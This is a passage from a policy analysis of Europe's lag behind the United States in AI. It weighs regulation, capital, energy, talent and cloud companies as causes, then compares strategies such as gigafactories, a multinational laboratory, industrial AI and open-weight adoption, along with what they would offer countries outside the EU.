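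Suppose the EU would have as many chips per person as Britain if it had never proposed the Act. The Act would then have reduced the EU's chips by about a third. That would be a serious loss, but it would explain only about 3% of the gap between the EU and the United States.

### Capital and a divided market

Tomić and Dragičević also tried to measure how much each cause contributes to the gap in R&D spending, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attribute 51% of the gap to divided capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries, 34% to public research spending and 12% to the supply of venture capital. They attribute 1.7% to regulation, though the true figure could be zero.

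That last number does not prove that the AI Act is harmless. The study measures regulation with an OECD index of how far general business rules restrict competition, which captures little of privacy or AI law. The shares also add up to more than 150% because the causes overlap, and the study covers all R&D, not only AI. The study is better evidence that finance and the mix of industries matter than that digital regulation does not matter.

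A lack of finance could help explain Europe's lag, since European start-ups raise almost as much as American ones at first but far less later. Prosus finds that American investors lead 73% of the large funding rounds for European AI companies. Promising companies can therefore get money from abroad, but their new investors may want them to grow in the United States. Weak prospects can also cause the lack of funding, since investors offer large sums only to companies that already look likely to succeed.

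A European company that wants to expand across the EU also has to deal with 27 sets of tax, employment and insolvency law, and with many languages. These national laws are regulation too, so regulation may be part of the reason for Europe's weakness even if the AI Act is not. EU-wide laws are meant to reduce the problem by replacing national rules with a single set, but they only partly succeed, because national authorities may enforce the same law differently. The venture capital study suggests that this inconsistency may have put some investors off.

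Market size cannot be the whole explanation, though. South Korea has a much smaller home market than the EU but leads the world in AI patents per person.

### Energy, talent and the missing cloud companies

Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, but this raises the cost of an AI data centre by a much smaller proportion. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If power costs €0.08 more per kilowatt-hour in Europe, that adds about €1,000 a year. If the chip and its share of the server cost €35,000 and last five years, the equipment costs €7,000 a year, and the extra spending on power equals about 14% of that.

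A difference of that size, or a long wait for a grid connection, could persuade a company to build its data centre in Texas instead of Germany. Chen reports that data centres already use 3% of the EU's electricity, and Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, warns that companies and developers will move to wherever the infrastructure is. But European developers can rent chips in Texas, so energy does more to explain where the chips are than who builds the best models.

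Researchers leave Europe as well. According to EPIC, the EU has a fifth as many of the world's top AI researchers as the United States. Euronews reports that three out of four Europeans who study for an AI doctorate at an American university stay in the United States for at least five years.

Tomić and Dragičević dispute that Europe is losing its talent. They find that people in the United States invent more AI patents for EU companies than people in the EU invent for American ones, by 98 to 77 in 2022. But they classify inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as an American inventor. Their figures therefore show cross-border employment but not emigration. Emigration is partly a result of Europe's lag in AI, because researchers go where they can find chips and high salaries.

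Europe probably has fewer AI chips than the United States mainly because it lacks large cloud companies. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, four have large cloud businesses. They had profits, customers and data centres before the AI boom. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Draghi reported that the largest European cloud company had only about 2% of the EU market.

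This explanation also fits Britain and Japan, neither of which has a cloud company of that size. The timing fits too, since Amazon launched its cloud business in 2006, ten years before the EU adopted the GDPR. The explanation does not show why Europe never produced such a company, though limited capital and a divided market are likely reasons. China built its own cloud companies while restricting foreign competitors, so light regulation was not the only way to produce one.

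### A false choice?

Anu Bradford argued in a 2024 article that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is a false one. She attributes Europe's weakness mainly to its divided digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent from abroad. Most of the evidence supports her on the main causes. But the withdrawal of American investors after the GDPR is good evidence that regulation also does some harm, at least for a time.

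Draghi and Bradford disagree less than the people who quote them, and mainly over how much of the blame digital rules deserve. Draghi also criticizes Europe's divided capital markets, and EEI's *AI competitiveness* (2026) highlights another of his central points, that Europe fails to turn its inventions into commercial products.

Tomić and Dragičević distinguish between simplifying a law's procedures and giving up its aims. For example, a small company could keep fewer records under the GDPR without its customers losing their privacy rights. Since fixed costs are hardest on young companies, such changes could be worthwhile even if regulation is a minor cause of the gap.

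Some supporters of the AI Act go further and expect it to help European companies. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that implementing the Act would make the EU less dependent on American suppliers in the long run, provided the EU also reforms its capital markets. A hospital or bank might be more willing to buy AI from a small supplier if the law guaranteed certain standards, but so far this is only a hope. The most encouraging precedent is green technology, where European patent applications grew by 20% after the EU announced its Green Deal in 2019, compared with 3% in the United States. But Europe was already ahead in that field, and the Green Deal came with a plan to mobilise €1 trillion of investment.

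## Which strategies could make Europe both inclusive and technologically strong?

European politicians, researchers and business leaders disagree about how to respond to Europe's shortage of AI chips, late-stage funding and large cloud companies. Some want to build frontier models, within the EU or with partners. Others would concentrate on AI for factories and hospitals, bargain for reliable access to American models, or give up the race for the best model and make better use of existing ones. The advocates of these strategies want different kinds of technological leadership, and most have written much more about Europe's interests than about what Kenya or Brazil would gain.

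### European models and data centres

The EU's largest AI spending plan is InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. It aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from companies and investors. About €20 billion of this would help build up to five gigafactories, data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The EU also supports smaller sites called AI factories, where researchers and start-ups can use public supercomputers. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, set the goal of making the EU "a leading AI continent".

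*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, from October 2025, reported that the EU was building 13 AI factories and that a call for gigafactories had attracted more than €230 billion in investment interest. But these expressions of interest are not binding, and the gigafactories are still plans. Chatham House puts the EU's €20 billion at about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners.

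Work on the models themselves is at an earlier stage. A forum of developers, investors, researchers and officials advises on a European Frontier AI Initiative, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. The office's next step is to prioritise the forum's recommendations.

Many advocates now want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5%. One group backing this target includes the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* that the world total will keep growing over that period.

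That growth makes the target very hard to reach. The EU has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents today. If the world's total quadrupled by 2030, which would be slow by recent standards, the EU would need between 16 and 17 million to meet the target. Five gigafactories would add 500,000 chips. Even if each chip equaled two and a half H100s, they would provide less than a tenth of the increase the EU needs.

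Private companies would therefore have to build most of the rest. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends special zones with faster permits, which would attract investors without much public spending. But American cloud companies could meet most of a target that counts chips by location, and European developers could still have little more compute than before.

The same problem affects *Europe 2031*, a scenario by experts with links to MIT, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It was published on 11 June 2026, the day before Washington's order to cut off Anthropic's newest models. In the scenario, a European official cannot persuade her superiors to invest faster, and by 2031 the EU is close to breaking up. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* summarises the scenario's remedy as making Europe the best place to build data centres, with lighter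 regulation in special zones. In return, Europe would seek guaranteed access to frontier models and keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction.

Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, objects that American suppliers remain subject to American law wherever their machines are. The June order supports his objection. However, a data centre in Spain could still run an open-weight model after such an order, so hosting the machines gives Europe some protection.

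The highest estimate of the cost for the EU to catch up is about €800 billion over three years. Soumaya Keynes, a columnist in The Straits Times, mentions the figure only to compare the idea with her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. That is €267 billion a year, more than the EU's annual budget and roughly 1.5% of its economic output. The EU agreed on a pandemic recovery package of about the same total size in 2020, so it could borrow this much. But that money went to every member state, while most of this money would go to a few data centres and their chip suppliers.

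Politicians have not yet decided how much funding to provide. In November, Aghion, several company heads and the AI researcher Yann LeCun asked for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026). The EU has been slow to act on earlier advice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* reports that governments and the Commission have carried out only 11% of the nearly 400 recommendations in Draghi's report.

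### A joint laboratory

Pooling resources with other countries would spread the cost and give some of them a vote. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with talent and computing power but no frontier developer. Its 29 contributors include a professor in South Korea, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, and Yoshua Bengio.

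One argument for training a model jointly is that the cost of training, unlike the cost of running the model, does not rise with the number of users in each country. Ten countries in a partnership could therefore pay for training once instead of ten times. Members could also share the cost of expert data labeling and try to recruit researchers who have left for the United States. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, since it includes people who have built careers in California and may not want to return.

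The main uncertainty is the cost. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht estimates in the essay *The Moonshot* (June 2026) that a joint laboratory would cost around $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would buy and house about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Another $25 billion would buy out roughly half of the existing AI companies in the participating countries.

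These estimates measure different things. The lower ones cover a single training run or machine. Leicht includes years of experiments, further training after the main run, and the AI agents that modern laboratories use to write their code. His total is closer to what a real competitor would have to pay, because a competitor would have to keep training new models. He admits that his figures could be off by a lot.

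Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea could be relied on to join, because the US could offer any of them data centres or exemptions from export controls to stay out. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money irreversibly in advance. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights.

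No government has set up such a laboratory. Leicht says people can read his essay as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay's honesty about the cost but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing.

### How well CERN and Airbus compare

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as precedents, and Leicht wants governments to own the laboratory at first, as they owned much of Airbus. Both organisations succeeded, but under much easier conditions.

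CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve European countries and now has 25 members. They pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote on CERN's council. CERN costs about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, whereas Leicht's proposed laboratory would cost around eighty times as much. Finance ministers who accept having the same vote as Estonia at CERN might not accept it on a project of that size.

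CERN was also able to work slowly. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider, its main accelerator, in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008. The delay did little harm because nobody else was building a comparable machine. An AI laboratory would have competitors, so it would be useless if it took fourteen years to train its first model.

The two would also share their results very differently. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its findings and keeps it out of military work, so its members have little to divide among themselves. A frontier model can earn billions and help people attack computer networks, so members would have to agree on who may sell it, use it for defence, and see its parameters.

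Airbus faced similar commercial questions. French and German companies founded it in 1970, with Spanish and British partners joining later, and governments lent money that the company repaid from sales. It did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Airbus could afford this slow start because an airliner can sell for decades. The A320 entered service in 1988, and airlines still order updated versions. A frontier AI model, by contrast, has only months to earn back its cost before a better one appears.

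Airbus also shows what can go wrong when partners divide the work by country. In 2006, workers in Toulouse found that wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380, partly because the design teams used different versions of the same software. The problem helped delay the aircraft by about two years. Leicht would spread his laboratory over several cities to attract talent and reduce the risk of relying on one country. The laboratory would therefore need much stronger central management than the early Airbus had.

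### AI for factories, farms and hospitals

Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, would rather Europe build on industries where it is already strong. According to *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told commissioners in September 2026, as the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models. He presented his blueprint to von der Leyen on 30 November.

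EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists six priority sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Ten initiatives each have a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. Snabe also asks for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding.

He argues that AI in the physical world needs engineering knowledge, good industrial data and places to deploy it, all of which Europe has. A chatbot company can collect text from the internet, but not twenty years of vibration readings from a turbine. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise describes physical and industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers.

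China has many of the same advantages. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, factories there installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total. Siemens' AI agent for industry has its strongest market in China. That is good for Siemens, but European factories will not gain an advantage over Chinese ones from a tool that both use.

Industrial AI also still needs compute. Snabe's initiatives include the 15% target, which would cost close to $600 billion to meet at Leicht's prices if the world total quadrupled. Industrial AI leaves open whose models the factories will use, which matters because Snabe wants Europe to depend less on other powers. *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (Vyggo, 2026) reports that the blueprint treats AI models, energy, computing power and chips as areas where Europe must become stronger.

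Snabe delivered the blueprint about four months early. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that he warned little time was left. But The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the blueprint as a non-binding roadmap. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, and ifeng reports that the Commission will assess progress in March. By then, three or four of the 12 to 18 months in Euronews' title will have passed.

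Some related money is already available. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports €1 billion in funding calls to help industry and public services adopt AI. In November, the Commission also proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in technology companies.

Critics saw the AI envoy post as mainly public relations when von der Leyen was first considering it in May, according to *EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Snabe's business connections raise a different concern. He will suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of the American AI company C3.ai during his mandate, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. His proposals would also benefit Siemens, though that does not make them wrong.

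### Trading industrial strengths for access

Leicht sees the joint laboratory as a last resort. He would prefer that allies make themselves so useful to the American AI industry that Washington has good reason not to cut them off. In an interview with Reed, he said the ideal is a supply chain integrated across the alliance, in which each country does what it does best. In *Import Imperatives*, he adds that governments should buy from several suppliers and keep less capable models of their own as a backup.

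Europe can offer American developers factory data that they lack, and its land and power grids could host data centres that are difficult to build in the United States. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Aghion, Vestager and their colleagues want an alliance of willing member states to use such chokepoints. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers insist on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies.

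Withholding ASML's machines would take effect slowly, however, whereas Washington's order in June stopped European access within hours. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new machines, chipmakers would keep using the ones they have, and a shortage might take a year or more to develop. Refusing spare parts and repairs would work faster. Either measure would raise the price of the chips Europe needs, and it would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, where most of ASML's advanced machines are, before it hurt the United States.

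In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that the whole bargain would deepen Europe's dependence, because the profits from a partnership go to whichever side can more easily leave. Once a factory has built an American model into its design, pricing and maintenance systems, it cannot easily leave. No long-term contract can foresee every change, so the supplier can worsen the terms later. She compares this with app stores, where two companies set the terms for the makers of about two million apps.

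An imaginary machine builder would gain €10 million a year from an American model and €7 million from an open-weight one. Before the builder signs, the American supplier can charge at most €3 million a year more than the open-weight alternative costs. Five years later, switching would cost the builder €20 million, or €4 million a year spread over five years. The supplier can then charge up to €7 million a year more than the alternative costs and still keep the customer. If the open-weight model had disappeared by then, the supplier could charge up to €10 million a year.

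The example supports Caffarra's worry, but it also suggests a remedy. The supplier has much less power if the builder keeps its data in a format that other models can use and regularly tests a replacement. Leicht's advice to have several suppliers and a backup would also reduce that power somewhat. Caffarra and Leicht disagree mainly about whether American companies also need Europe enough to keep their side of the deal. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, quotes Leicht's claim that allies with factories would gain leverage over the American AI industry, and replies that Europe must build its own computing power and software instead. That would be safer, but it has the same drawbacks as the first strategy.

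Germany has already taken a step towards closer integration. On 19 October two of its ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for industry, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz urged companies to make their data available, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). Companies that share data before securing anything in return give up some of the leverage Leicht is counting on.

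### Leaving the frontier race

Caudron wants Europe to stop competing for the most capable model and concentrate on the most useful ones. He compares frontier models to a Ferrari, which would do less to improve transport in Paris than electric bikes, small cars and good public transport. He argues that most companies and public offices can do their everyday work with last year's model or an open-weight one.

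Wider adoption of AI is probably the cheapest strategy, and Europe starts from a fairly good position, with AI use at about the American level. There is still a lot of room for growth, since the European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 reported that 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) also argues that the contest middle powers can win is adapting AI to their governments and economies, but it refers to frontier AI, whereas Caudron would accept less advanced AI.

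His argument is convincing for translation, customer service or sorting documents, where a slightly better model adds little. It is much weaker where people compete against each other. A bank's defences need to be as good as the attacks against it, so a model that worked well last year may fail this year. Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind in cyber capabilities than in general use.

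Caudron answers that no superpower could use AI as a weapon on a large scale without bringing down the whole world order. Even if he is right, governments can apply pressure on a smaller scale. The United States cut foreigners off from two models for almost three weeks in June without causing such a collapse.

The strategy also depends on other developers continuing to publish good models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes two possible futures. If frontier models pull well ahead of open ones, countries will find it hard to avoid American technology. If open models stay close to the frontier, countries could build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware, but only if enough of them agree on common standards for buying and using it. Caudron wants to work with countries such as Canada and Japan, which would make such an agreement easier, but he would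 still rely largely on Chinese developers for the best open-weight models.

### One large site or many small ones

The EU faces a similar choice between including all its member states and concentrating on a few. Every member state contributes to the EU budget, and most would like to host something it funds. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 AI factories in 16 member states. Seven more member states received "antennas", local offices that connect researchers and companies to a factory elsewhere.

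Spreading facilities this way is good for running models, teaching engineers and helping local companies, but poor for training frontier models. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow that exchange. The table shows how long a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take if each chip matched an H100's real-world performance. The chip counts come from Abecassis and colleagues.

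| Site | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter supercomputer in Germany (running) | 24,000 | About 3 years |
| One gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | About 9 months |
| Five gigafactories working together perfectly (planned) | 500,000 | Just under 2 months |

Newer chips would shorten all of these times. But the time in the last row is not achievable in practice, because five sites in different countries would lose speed when working together. Putting all 500,000 chips in one place would make better use of them for training, but that site would need a huge supply of electricity and an accident there could stop everything.

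The contest to host gigafactories will test how much concentration governments will accept. The first call in 2025 drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, and at most five will win. If the losers demand smaller sites as compensation, the EU could end up with a fair distribution of data centres but none large enough to train a competitive model.

Countries can share a supercomputer instead of each building one. LUMI, in Finland, belongs partly to a consortium of eleven countries, which divide about half of its computing time according to what each paid. Small states probably gain more from such guaranteed time than from hosting a small data centre, which employs few people once it is running. Companies in Malta would still need local engineers to help them use a shared supercomputer, so the antennas make sense alongside a few large sites.

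Aghion and Vestager's group wants an alliance of willing member states, which would be another way to avoid dividing everything among all 27 countries. It could start without waiting for reluctant governments. But the countries that stayed out would have no vote on where the machines go, and they might be the ones least able to afford joining.

### What other countries would gain

LUMI's consortium includes Norway, Switzerland and Iceland, which are outside the EU. The AI factories also have antennas in six non-EU countries: Britain, Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia and Switzerland. Both arrangements give non-EU countries a real share of the benefits, but all of these countries are European, and none has a vote on EU AI law.

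CERN goes further, with India, Pakistan and Brazil as associate members. They pay at least a tenth of what a full member of their size would. In return, their scientists can work there and their companies can bid for contracts, but they have no vote on its council. Leicht proposes a similar arrangement for countries that pay for access. Kenya's government might find even the lower fee too high, and a frontier AI laboratory would be much less willing than CERN to admit foreign researchers.

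The other strategies give poorer countries even less of a say. A deal between the EU and the United States would not guarantee access for Ghana, and if Europe received special treatment, it would have less reason to object when others were cut off. The United States might also ask for lighter regulation in return, weakening protections that also benefit people outside Europe. Industrial AI would reach poorer countries mainly as machines and software for sale.

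Useful adoption would be the easiest to share. If a Portuguese hospital adapted an open-weight model to read medical records, hospitals in Brazil and Mozambique could adjust it to their needs without asking for access to a frontier model. The EU would have to publish the tools and help pay for local computers, training and testing. None of the five strategies sets aside money for this, although it would cost very little compared with a gigafactory.

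In the table below, "achieved" means that something existed by December 2026, "planned" means that the EU or its envoy had put it forward, and "proposed" means that only outside experts had done so.

| Strategy | Technological leadership | Regulatory leadership | Voice for countries outside the EU | Benefits for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European models and compute | Public supercomputers achieved; gigafactories planned | More developers under direct EU control, if the plans succeed | Little | Access for some neighbours achieved |
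| Joint laboratory | Frontier models proposed | Shared safety rules possible | Votes for a few rich partners proposed | Access for countries that pay proposed |
| Industrial AI | Strong companies achieved; EU-wide programme planned | Certification of AI models planned | Little | Products to buy |
| Trading strengths for access | ASML's position achieved; secure access to models proposed | Could weaken under American pressure | None | Uncertain |
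| Useful adoption | Use at the American level achieved; better use proposed | Common buying standards proposed | Cooperation with other middle powers proposed | Shared tools possible |
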